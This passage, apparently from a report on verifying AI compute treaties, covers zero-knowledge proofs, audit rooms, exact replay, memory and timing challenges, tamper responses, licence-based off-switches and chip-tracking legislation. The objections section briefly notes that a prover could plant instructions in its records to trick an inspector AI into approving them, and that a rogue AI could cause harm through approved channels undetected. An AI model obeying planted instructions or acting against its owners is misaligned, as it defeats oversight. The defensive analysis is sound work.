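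Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. An early system called ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million parameters (roughly, weights). A later system, zkLLM, proved one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on a single NVIDIA A100. Without the proof, that GPU would normally finish the pass in less than a second.

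Sampling makes the amount of computation more manageable, because the prover has to produce proofs only for the challenged records. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If it used 100 of those GPUs for proofs, it could produce almost 11,000 a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

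Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Cankaya assumes the cost per proof rises with the square root of model size, as it did in the zkLLM tests, so a proof for a model 100 times larger would cost ten times as much. The tests did not include a model near that size. The table adds a more pessimistic case in which the cost rises in proportion to size.

| Model size and assumed growth in cost | GPU time per proof | GPUs needed for about 10,800 proofs a day | Share of the 200,000 GPUs |
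|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, as measured | 803 seconds | 100 | 0.05% |
| 1.3 trillion, square-root growth | 8,030 seconds | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 trillion, proportional growth | 80,300 seconds | 10,000 | 5% |

Even the pessimistic case might be affordable under a treaty that governments took seriously. Faster hardware for proofs could also cut the time by a factor of 10 to 100, according to a survey that Cankaya cites. A harder problem is that standard systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers, which companies may regard as a trade secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of one older type of network, revealing only its approximate scale.

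The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, while accelerators round decimal fractions. Using whole numbers made almost no difference to the quality of the 13-billion-parameter model, but its outputs would not exactly match the recorded ones. Proving an exact match would require reproducing the accelerator's rounding inside the proof, and nobody has yet worked out how to do that efficiently. Screening a conversation for forbidden uses would require further proofs, because the screening program's own computation would also have to be proved.

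Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) make a more ambitious claim in their title, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, though earlier systems had proved only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters. They point out that governments increasingly use training compute to identify the most powerful models, but have to rely on companies' own reports. An agreement in the next few years would probably still need an audit room, and could use proofs for a small number of records as a further check.

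### Objections to the audit room

Cankaya published his draft on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to find mistakes. The most serious criticism concerned false alarms. One commenter argued that a cheat could keep its violations about as common as the screening software's errors, until the verifier learned to ignore the warnings. If 0.1% of the sampled answers broke the rules, and the software caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about half of its warnings would be false.

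Judging the purpose of a conversation would probably require an AI model, which Cankaya calls an inspector agent. In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, Anthropic's model Claude judged from power, temperature and similar readings whether a job was training or inference. Deciding whether a conversation about chemistry serves a weapons programme is much harder. Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use Claude, and the company has deliberately not connected it to automatic enforcement. A prover could also plant instructions in its records that trick the inspector into approving the records.

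Comparing the three clusters' verdicts doesn't solve this. If all three run the same inspector, they repeat its mistakes, and if each runs a different one, honest disagreements will block verdicts and use up the fault budget. Cankaya wants the parties to find the typical false alarms in tests before deployment, and to agree on stages of investigation that end by attributing each alarm to error or malice. But he hasn't designed those stages, and the commenter was right to call this the least developed part of the proposal. The problem is much smaller for rules about which models a company may run, since software can check a model against an approved list without judgement. An early agreement could limit the audit room to such questions.

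Another reader worried that the prover would control the sampling, the grouping of packets into hashes and the fault budget. In the draft, though, the verifier picks the challenges at random, and both sides must agree on the grouping and the fault budget. The same reader pointed out that the design considers only human adversaries. An AI model acting against its owner's wishes could do harm through approved channels, and its records would pass the replay because they would be accurate. A treaty's penalties might not deter it either. Only the room's screening software could catch the harm, and only if the verifier happened to challenge the right record.

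The critic also objected that exact replay would force companies to freeze or re-engineer all their software, and that they would move serious work to unmonitored machines instead. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already the norm for inference, as he had found in tests for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya agreed that training is a different problem and suggested starting with inference, relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

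## What still depends on the accelerator's own firmware

An audit room relies little on the firmware in the prover's accelerators, because other machines in the room repeat the computation and a false record from the original chip would show up as a mismatch. Most other designs require the accelerator to behave correctly in some way, and the consequences depend on whose company made it.

NVIDIA could sign firmware that helps the prover cheat when its chips are in an American data centre, because it is on the prover's side there. In a Chinese data centre, NVIDIA is on the verifier's side and could sign firmware that shuts down the prover's chips or leaks its secrets.

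| Design | What the accelerator must do correctly | What a cheating prover could do, perhaps with the vendor's help | What the vendor or its government could do against the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking chip built into the accelerator | Give the checker true data, instructions and operation counts | Falsify the counts, if the vendor cooperates | Hide a leak or an off-switch in either part |
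| Checking chip added in the network card | Count operations; nothing for rules about traffic between servers | Disconnect the card, unless an enclosure prevents it | Sabotage the accelerator, though not the jointly checked card |
| Firmware only | Everything | Load unsigned firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage, or have the vendor sign it | Control the whole check |
| Software only | Report its identity and software truthfully | Run undeclared work outside the protected environment | Forge incriminating reports or read protected data |
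| Sealed enclosure alone | Everything, since a seal measures no computation | Run any firmware the vendor signs | Anything that needs no physical access |
| Gateway | Nothing | Keep the results of hidden work inside | Hide secrets in the model's answers |
| Audit room | Nothing | Leave work out of the records | Leak about one bit with each deliberate fault |

The checking chip's weakest point is its reliance on operation counts from the accelerator's firmware. If the firmware counted only nine of every ten operations, an owner could exceed a training limit by 11% and still receive a valid certificate.

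Even an accurate accelerator would not guarantee a complete log. Baker and colleagues describe certificates in which the system software records each job, and warn that a malicious server processor could give unlogged instructions to an accelerator that follows the rules. Malicious accelerators could also exchange data without logging it.

### What an intact seal leaves open

An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the enclosure at that point, but it doesn't show that the firmware is unchanged, because new firmware arrives through the data cable. The owner can load an update signed by the vendor and restart the machine, and the chip will accept it because the signature is valid. If the new firmware counts operations incorrectly, inspectors would still find the seal intact.

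The vendor holds the signing keys, so it still controls what firmware the chip runs. Some chips also have rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe as accepting only firmware with a version number above a stored value. This stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with known flaws, but it could also stop the parties from returning to a version they had both examined if a later update looked suspicious.

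A gateway would help here because it hashes all incoming traffic, which leaves a record of every firmware file that passes through it. The audit room could check that each file was an approved version. But the vendor may have put hostile code in the chip before delivery, and a few words in a customer's question could activate it.

Petrie and colleagues want companies to publish the firmware source code for existing parts, such as NVIDIA's GPU System Processor, a control processor that can access everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. Both sides could then read the code, compile it themselves and compare its fingerprint with the one the chip reports. This would make it much harder to hide a back door in the published firmware. However, the fingerprint would still come from the chip, and only the vendor could sign a corrected version of the firmware. Sharing control of the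 signing keys would probably require the vendor to change the code built into the chip, which means making new chips.

### What a gateway cannot detect

The gateway avoids these problems because it doesn't use reports from the accelerator. But a prover could train a secret model and use it only inside the building, and no trace of the training would cross the gateway.

To catch such work, Cankaya and colleagues recommend internal taps, which would not need the firmware's help either but would have to handle far more data. The taps would still miss a job that fits on one accelerator, or on a group of accelerators whose links have no tap.

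### Repeating the computation

Replaying a computation removes the need to trust the result the accelerator reports, provided that the verifier can tell normal variation from falsification. Honest replays can differ slightly because rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, a chip that keeps only three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

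The order in which an accelerator adds numbers can change the rounded result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size. In one Thinking Machines Lab test, a model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

One solution is to tolerate differences up to a limit. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have the prover and verifier use the same seed for the model's random choices. For each possible token *i*, the model computes a score:

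*z*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

Here *l*ᵢ is the model's rating of the token, *T* is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choices are), and *g*ᵢ is a random number generated from the shared seed. The model picks the token with the highest score. The verifier recomputes the scores and measures how far the score of the prover's token falls below that of the verifier's top choice. If both chose the same token, the difference is zero.

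More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. Karvonen and colleagues average the differences over many tokens and compare the result with runs known to be honest.

They tested whether this would expose a prover that secretly ran a 4-bit version of a model, which stores each weight in only four bits. This takes less memory and could free capacity for hidden work. With 300 tokens, the method separated the 4-bit outputs from honest ones with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A variant that compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers needed only two tokens. But the variant shows only that the text and the numbers match, so a prover could write any text and compute matching numbers afterwards.

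When Karvonen and colleagues accepted both A100 and H200 accelerators as honest for the model Qwen3-30B, they had to allow a wider range of differences, which made a small change in temperature harder to detect. The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the model's software, and honest runs on trusted hardware to set the limit on those differences.

The alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. For *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya ran unmodified inference software on rented NVIDIA GPUs, typically with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When he kept the GPU model, software, number format and division of work between GPUs the same, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards.

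He found one real source of randomness. In a routine for certain compressed models, many threads add their results to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. Switching to another routine removed the randomness.

The batch size often changed the results, but the text of the other requests in the batch never did. The prover would therefore need to record only one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model. This could avoid the 20% slowdown from Thinking Machines Lab's method for making results independent of batch size.

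*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found the same pattern in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered them slightly. In one compressed format, however, results varied by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. A prover using such a format would have to store the whole batch for replay.

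Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100). Most of his tests covered single blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, but he also reproduced a complete pass through its 36 layers. To imitate one special circuit, he had to record the GPU's outputs for every possible input in a 4-gigabyte table. A verifier could use such a program without owning the prover's hardware, so the replay would not depend on the vendor's firmware.

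This is strong evidence for small models on the GPUs he tested. The program is a proof of concept, and nobody has shown that it would be fast enough for leading models. Even so, exact replay removes the dependence on firmware for any result that inspectors choose to check. It can also expose some undeclared work, because adding a request to a batch may change the rounding so that it no longer matches the declared batch size. Karvonen and colleagues' method would probably treat the same difference as harmless noise.

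### Testing what is in memory

Inspectors could also test the hardware directly. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a machine for a piece of data that should be in its memory and times the answer. A machine that has to fetch the data from elsewhere takes longer.

Cankaya estimates that a server takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own main memory and 1,000 to 2,000 to fetch data from another server. On a well-tuned connection, random delays should range from tens to the low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. But he knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's. An earlier scheme for phones placed the timer on the SIM card because network delays varied too much. An AI cluster might need a probe close to each server, which would be much more expensive than adding the timing function to existing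 taps.

The memory wipes proposed for shielded clusters use the same test after the verifier has filled the machine's memory with random data. If the prover has kept 1% of the memory for something else, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 requests will be for missing data.

A group of 576 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each has 46 terabytes in total. Filling that memory through one 400-gigabit link would take about 15 minutes, not counting the servers' other memory. Amodo Design's experiments with wipes are at an early stage.

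A dishonest prover has several ways to pass. It could store the random data on a neighbouring machine, which the timing must rule out. The verifier can rely less on precise timing by disconnecting the machines from one another during the wipe, but this is slower. The prover could also keep its own files in the spare capacity that solid-state drives hide from their users. If the machine generated the random data itself from a short seed, it could keep only the seed and recreate each piece on request. Sending the data from outside prevents this.

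The test doesn't depend on the firmware reporting truthfully, because a wrong or late answer fails. But the verifier has to know how much memory is installed. A vendor working with the prover could install more than it declares and have the firmware hide the rest, so the verifier has to rely partly on inspecting the hardware instead of trusting the firmware.

### Putting the checker in the memory

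Cankaya and colleagues mention Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025), which proposes a chiplet that would monitor memory traffic as part of the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory. A chiplet is a small chip that shares a package with others.

Petrie and Aarne give several reasons for putting a checker in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory. The checker would have direct access to the weights and intermediate results, so it could take snapshots and recheck a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. All leading accelerators use this memory, which is difficult to make, and one checker design might work with many of them. Memory companies such as Samsung are already trying to add processors to it for other reasons.

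The checker could not easily record all of an H100's memory traffic. To hash it all, the chiplet would need about 3,750 copies of the simple hashing circuit described earlier, or some 375 million transistors. Taking snapshots at random moments would require far less circuitry.

The chiplet would greatly reduce the dependence on the accelerator's firmware, because the snapshots would not match the declared work if the firmware scrambled the data before storing them. However, a very small job might fit in the main chip's own working memory and never reach the chiplet. The parties would instead have to trust the memory manufacturer or supervise its factory. Existing accelerators could not be upgraded this way, and new ones would face the same delays as any other integrated design.

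### Timing puzzles for GPUs

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. They set the GPU a puzzle and measure how quickly it answers, since a GPU that is busy with something else should take longer. They tested four kinds:

- **Search puzzles** ask for an input whose hash meets a certain condition. They use the GPU's general computing units and memory.
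- **Delay puzzles** consist of long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a chain.
- **Matrix puzzles** use the specialised circuits that do most of the work in AI models.
- **Memory puzzles** require the GPU to use a large block of random data that should already be in its memory.

On a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU, search puzzles took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and the slowdown was greater with a 9-gigabyte model than with a 2-gigabyte one. Times for delay puzzles varied much less. Matrix puzzles on an H100 also slowed down more when the GPU was running a larger model.

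The memory puzzle gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues placed a 60-gigabyte block in either an H100's memory or the server's main memory and took 550 measurements. The timings for the two locations differed by more than 350 milliseconds. When they ran a model with 72 billion parameters, part of the block no longer fit in the GPU's memory and the answers became visibly slower.

They didn't test a neighbouring GPU as the hiding place. An H100's links to its neighbours are about seven times as fast as its connection to the rest of the server, so the gap might shrink to about 50 milliseconds. A neighbour could also solve the other puzzles for the busy GPU. Monfared and colleagues propose using rounding errors to identify the model of GPU that answered, but this cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model. In a large cluster, the verifier would have to challenge all connected GPUs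 at once so that none was free to help.

The puzzles also take capacity from legitimate work. In ten-minute tests, the search and delay puzzles noticeably reduced the number of tokens the GPU produced. The memory puzzle had almost no effect on speed, but its block would occupy three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte GPU, so it suits machines that are supposed to be idle.

Monfared and colleagues report no rates of false alarms or missed violations, and they don't claim to prove what a GPU did. At best, the puzzles reveal that something is using the GPU. Using them reduces the need to trust the firmware's usage reports, but only if the verifier already knows how busy the GPU should be.

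### Looking for a hidden 1%

Suppose the owner of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators claims that 1,000 of them (1%) are idle but uses them for undeclared work. At the speed per chip used in earlier examples, those 1,000 would perform 10²⁴ operations in under twelve days.

If the results stay inside, the seals remain intact and every hash at the gateway is correct. The verifier could challenge 3,200 records and find nothing wrong, because the prover has falsified none of them. Measuring each rack's power use would be more effective. If each accelerator can draw 1,200 watts, as NVIDIA's B200 can, the 1,000 supposedly idle ones could together draw up to 1.2 megawatts.

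Memory challenges could also find them. A random sample of 300 accelerators would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. But if the verifier's data filled only 60 of each accelerator's 80 gigabytes, the 1,000 accelerators would still have 20 terabytes free in total, enough to train a large model. The data should therefore fill nearly all the memory on idle machines.

Even if the challenges failed, weekly wipes would limit the hidden job to about 6 × 10²³ operations before erasing its progress, provided that they also covered any drives where the prover might save a copy. A half-hour wipe would take up 0.3% of the cluster's working time, and wiping the drives would add to this.

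A checking chip in each network card could stop the job sooner by blocking data sent between accelerators outside a declared cluster. The owner might then keep the work within a single rack of 72 accelerators, whose direct links bypass the cards. That job would take about 160 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so weekly wipes would be even more effective against it.

The owner could instead spread the hidden work across the cluster by adding undeclared requests to legitimate batches. If a normal batch contains 32 requests, one more adds about 3% to the work, so the owner would need to do this in about a third of all passes to use 1% of the capacity. Power meters and memory challenges would be unlikely to detect this.

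Exact replay might reveal extra requests. If every extra request changed the rounding, replaying ten randomly chosen passes would have a 98% chance of revealing at least one. In Cankaya's tests, however, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results. If only half the extra requests changed the rounding, the verifier would need to replay about 20 passes for a 97% chance.

The owner could declare the true batch size and invent a harmless request to fill the extra place. Rounding would not expose this, because the text of one request didn't affect the results of the others. The audit room would have to match each request in the batch with an answer that had passed through the gateway, and the owner would have to explain any request without one.

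Work done while an accelerator has no customers to serve is the hardest to detect. It leaves no trace in the declared results, and short jobs can finish between wipes. The verifier could fill the idle time with puzzles, but this would use more electricity, and the verifier would have to recognise a delay of about 1%.

Cankaya's alternative is resource accounting, which uses the replayed records to calculate how busy each accelerator should have been and compares this with the work it delivered. The calculation could find a hidden 1% only if it were accurate to better than 1%, even after allowing for the time real clusters lose to faults and uneven demand. He refers to unpublished work on the method but gives no measurements of its accuracy.

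## When tampering is detected, shut down or report

A broken seal, a tripped sensor or a failed memory challenge may mean that something is wrong with a server. The parties have to agree beforehand on how to respond, because some responses take effect within milliseconds and are irreversible.

| Response | What happens | Rule it suits | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | The module records the time and the sensor reading for the next inspection | Limits on past work | None needed |
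| Alert both parties | Prover and verifier receive the same signed message | Rules that depend on prompt inspection | None needed |
| Withhold attestation | The module stops signing statements of compliance | Claims the owner wants to prove, such as a model's training total | Resume after inspection |
| Erase keys | The module wipes the keys it uses for signing and decrypting | Protection of weights and of the module's own reports | Both parties install new keys |
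| Suspend the server | Its accelerators stop until both sides agree to restart them | Promises about future use | Restart |
| Destroy the chip | The accelerators never work again | Promises that must survive the expulsion of inspectors | None |

As with enclosures, evidence of tampering is enough for checking past work, but promises about future use need an active response. Petrie and Aarne are considering an overt adversary, who doesn't mind being caught. A seal would not deter a state that was willing to expel the inspectors and cut its enclosures open in public.

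As given earlier, cheating is deterred when ε × *c* > *g*. Seals and alarms raise ε, the chance that the cheater is caught, while shutting down the hardware reduces *g*, what the cheater gains.

Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theory model of when an agreement would hold without automatic enforcement. It could be stable if a defector would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, if the parties saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in uncoordinated development, and if they valued victory at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying in. If automatic shutdown cut the defector's chance of winning to 50%, the agreement would hold until victory was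 worth about 2.2 times the existing balance. Shutdown therefore adds some stability, but it is not essential in this model.

### Silence as an alarm

An attacker can stop an alert by cutting the cable that carries it. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. Like an attestation report, the signal has to carry a signature and a fresh number.

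Ordinary breakdowns would also cause silence. At the failure rate of 5% a year used earlier, about 14 accelerators in a cluster of 100,000 would go silent every day. It would be better for the module to send the signal, using its own battery, so that a dead accelerator doesn't look like a break-in.

Erasing the keys is the natural next step, since a thief who reached the signing key could forge "all OK" signals from another machine. The sensors have to trigger the erasure immediately. The owner would lose any data that only those keys could decrypt, and so would need backups elsewhere.

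Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip permanently. Capacitors could send an excessive voltage through critical parts of the chip, which would work on existing accelerators. New chips could have thousands or millions of antifuses spread through them. These are tiny links that a high voltage permanently closes, and closing the wrong pattern would make the chip useless. A more experimental method is a thin layer of nanothermite that could burn the chip's surface. An early system might simply wipe the memory that the chip needs to start up.

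Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The guarantee processor exchanges messages with other machines and accepts new programs, so a stolen update key or a flaw in its code might let an outsider control it. That outsider could block the accelerator's work but not destroy the chip, and the owner could recover.

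The separation offers less protection against a saboteur inside the building. Someone who drills into one enclosure destroys eight accelerators, but the same person could do that with a hammer. A disturbance that reaches many enclosures is more dangerous. For example, if the temperature sensors could trigger destruction, a saboteur might destroy the whole cluster by disabling the cooling.

### What false alarms would cost

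Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare but set no rate. Suppose each sealed server enclosure gives one false alarm per 100 years of operation, an impressive record for a single device. The cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 enclosures, so it would have 125 false alarms a year, about one every three days.

The loss depends mainly on how much equipment each alarm stops. The table assumes pods of 4,000 accelerators, independent alarms, and enough inspectors to handle several alarms at once.

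| What stops | Accelerators | Capacity lost if each stop lasts a day | Capacity lost if each stop lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| One pod | 4,000 | 1.4% | 9% |
| Whole site | 100,000 | 29% | 91% |

Stopping one server removes almost no capacity, although it can interrupt a training run that uses the whole cluster. Operators already handle such interruptions. The cluster would have about 5,000 accelerator failures a year, so 125 false alarms would add only 2.5% to the incidents they handle. Stopping a pod for a day causes a large but tolerable loss of capacity, while stopping the site would be unacceptable at this alarm rate.

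Even if each alarm destroyed only one server, the owner would lose 1,000 accelerators a year, worth about $56 million at $4 million per rack of 72. If each alarm destroyed a pod, half the cluster would be gone in about seven weeks.

Real attacks are likely to be much rarer than false alarms. If somebody tampered with one enclosure every ten years, and the sensors always detected it, the parties would face about 1,250 false alarms for each real one. Inspectors can look for tool marks to tell the difference, but an automatic circuit responds to every alarm as if it were real.

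Requiring two sensors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each sensor had one false alarm per 100 years, and an alarm counted only when both tripped within the same hour, independent faults would cause a false alarm about once in 3,500 years across the whole cluster. But an attacker would then need to disable only one of the two sensors. Petrie and Aarne want each sensor to be able to trigger the response alone, which with three sensors would raise the total to 375 false alarms a year.

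A reasonable compromise would let any single sensor erase the keys, suspend the server and alert both parties, but require several sensors to be triggered before anything permanent happens. Two sensors can still give false alarms for the same reason, such as an earthquake or a bad batch of batteries, so the combined false alarm rate would be higher than calculated.

### Chips that need permission to keep working

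An off-switch can work without a sensor to trigger it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block would stop part of the chip unless it had recently received permission.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, which might be as simple as sending data left or right.

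A new random number each time prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The main design stores no secret on the chip, so a thief has nothing to extract. To free the chip from licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. He also suggests mixing in blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, or none, in case one method fails.

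The licence has to lapse by default because the owner controls the chip's connections and could block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues make the same point about FlexHEG's licences, which they call the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

The length of a licence determines how much computation an owner could perform after breaking an agreement. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, the cluster performs 10²⁵ operations a day. If the owner expelled the inspectors just after renewing a three-month licence, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, nine times the earlier training limit. With a three-day licence it could perform 3 × 10²⁵, well below the limit. Petrie's allowance is measured in operations, not days, so an idle chip would keep its unused allowance, and the authoriser would need to cap how much each chip could store.

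Short licences make accidental shutdowns more likely, because chips that lost their connection to the authoriser would stop when their allowances ran out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently, so the authoriser needs copies in several places. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie would divide control of the key among several parties and use different keys for different batches of chips.

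A rigged chip could also use the random numbers to leak secrets. A round of requests takes about 10 kilobytes per chip, or a gigabyte for the whole cluster. If a rival government issued the licences, the chip could send that government an encrypted secret disguised as random numbers, and two of the numbers could hold a 256-bit key. The gateway usually checks for tampering by replaying the computation, but this would not expose the leak, because nobody can recompute a truly random number.

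Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to stop a well-funded group outside government, with perhaps a billion dollars, from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats defending against a state that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious goal. The off-switch has not been built, and it requires new accelerators, so it would face the same several-year wait as FlexHEG's integrated version.

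### Sabotage, coercion and crises

The argument for automatic shutdown is that it leaves an attacker no time to exploit a breach. This is convincing for secrets, because an attacker can copy a key before an inspector can respond, but much weaker for computing power. An attacker who opened one server and used its eight accelerators for three days would get about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching even the strict treaty threshold of 10²⁴ in that time would take about 420 servers, and 420 alarms in three days would clearly exceed the normal rate.

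The parties can therefore erase keys immediately and allow a delay before anything more drastic. During a three-day delay, both sides could examine the server and agree to restart it. A delay helps less if the owner refuses to let inspectors in, but licences that expire would cover that case without destroying anything.

Whoever issues the licences gains power over the chips' owner, and requiring several signatures only helps if the parties choose the right number. If two rivals must both sign, either can stop the other's data centres by refusing, perhaps to win a trade dispute. If one signature is enough, each can license its own chips and the rule doesn't constrain either of them. If a third party can also sign and any two of the three signatures are enough, the owner can keep its chips running with the third party's agreement, even if the rival refuses. The third party then decides every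 dispute, so the rivals would have to find one that neither could pressure.

Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in having one bloc design the guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let the designer restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They think this approach could work better for enclosures, since each bloc would want to build one that the other could not open.

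Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. They also propose binding commitments, in which an owner irrevocably locks its own devices into a set of rules for a fixed period. No outsider could then halt the chips arbitrarily. Each side could commit a few devices at a time while watching the other do the same, and promise to renew well before the period ended, so that a failure to renew would be a warning.

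A false shutdown could do the most harm during an international crisis. At one false alarm every three days, a two-week crisis would include about five. Both sides could treat these as routine if each one stopped only a server and they already knew the normal rate, but if each one stopped a whole site, the owner might reasonably suspect the start of an attack.

Military users would object most strongly, because they can't depend on an AI system that stops when a rival withholds a signature. Governments could exempt declared military sites from shutdown and use the modules to show that civilian models aren't used there. Petrie and colleagues describe devices that encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices in known civilian data centres can decrypt them. But an exempt site could still train a forbidden model. Ordinary seals and inspections would have to cover that risk, and the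 armed forces might not accept them.

For a first agreement, suspending one server and reporting to both sides looks like the better choice. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of these enclosures in a working data centre, and until someone does, an owner has good reason to refuse any device that can destroy its hardware.

### The H20 dispute and American tracking proposals

Suspicion of an off-switch can cause trouble even if none exists. In mid-July 2025, the United States allowed NVIDIA to resume selling the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for China to comply with American export limits. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown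 technology as mature.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied that one existed, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Gu and colleagues' tests of the H100 showed that outsiders can't easily settle such a question.

The American proposal behind the dispute was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to track the location of their advanced processors and notify the government if they suspected prohibited users had them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip.

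A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Petrie and colleagues warn that this becomes an off-switch if the chip works only with a confirmed location, because whoever runs the trusted computer can stop the chip by not replying to its requests. They suggest anonymous requests and trusted computers run by several states.

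The Act would also allow simpler methods. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lists periodic on-site audits as one option and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound and would apply equally to visits that check seals.

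The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm Foster's account.

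On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking chips' identity and location. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool's software on each server has read-only access and reports to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell and newer chips it also uses attestation. Fleet Intelligence reports but does not shut chips down, and a rival state would again have to trust the vendor.

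Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Foster plans a stricter bill next year. According to Infobae, it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. If American authorities alone could issue those licences, China's suspicion about the H20 would be true of every new chip the law covered.

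## Custody of the seals, inspection schedules and disputes

Suspending a server and alerting both sides cover only the first minutes after an alarm. Someone then has to examine the seal, find out who broke it and convince other governments of the answer. Whether they can do this depends on who has held the seals and records since the enclosure left the factory, and on how often inspectors visit. Cankaya notes that a complete design must secure every stage of the equipment's life, but his draft leaves most of those stages to later work. Arms-control treaties offer rules for many of these stages.

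### From the factory to the scrapyard

Aarne and Petrie list three ways to tamper with a FlexHEG device. An attacker could compromise the factory, divert finished devices to a secret data centre, or open them in a known data centre without moving them. Joint supervision of the factory addresses the first. If the two sides can't agree on a single enclosure, Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two, each made by a different bloc. An attacker would have to defeat both, although heat would also have to pass through both.

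Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Each enclosure could be added to the registry at the factory under a serial number. Similarly, the US-Russian treaty New START gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. The two countries exchanged full lists twice a year, so inspectors could check any missile against them.

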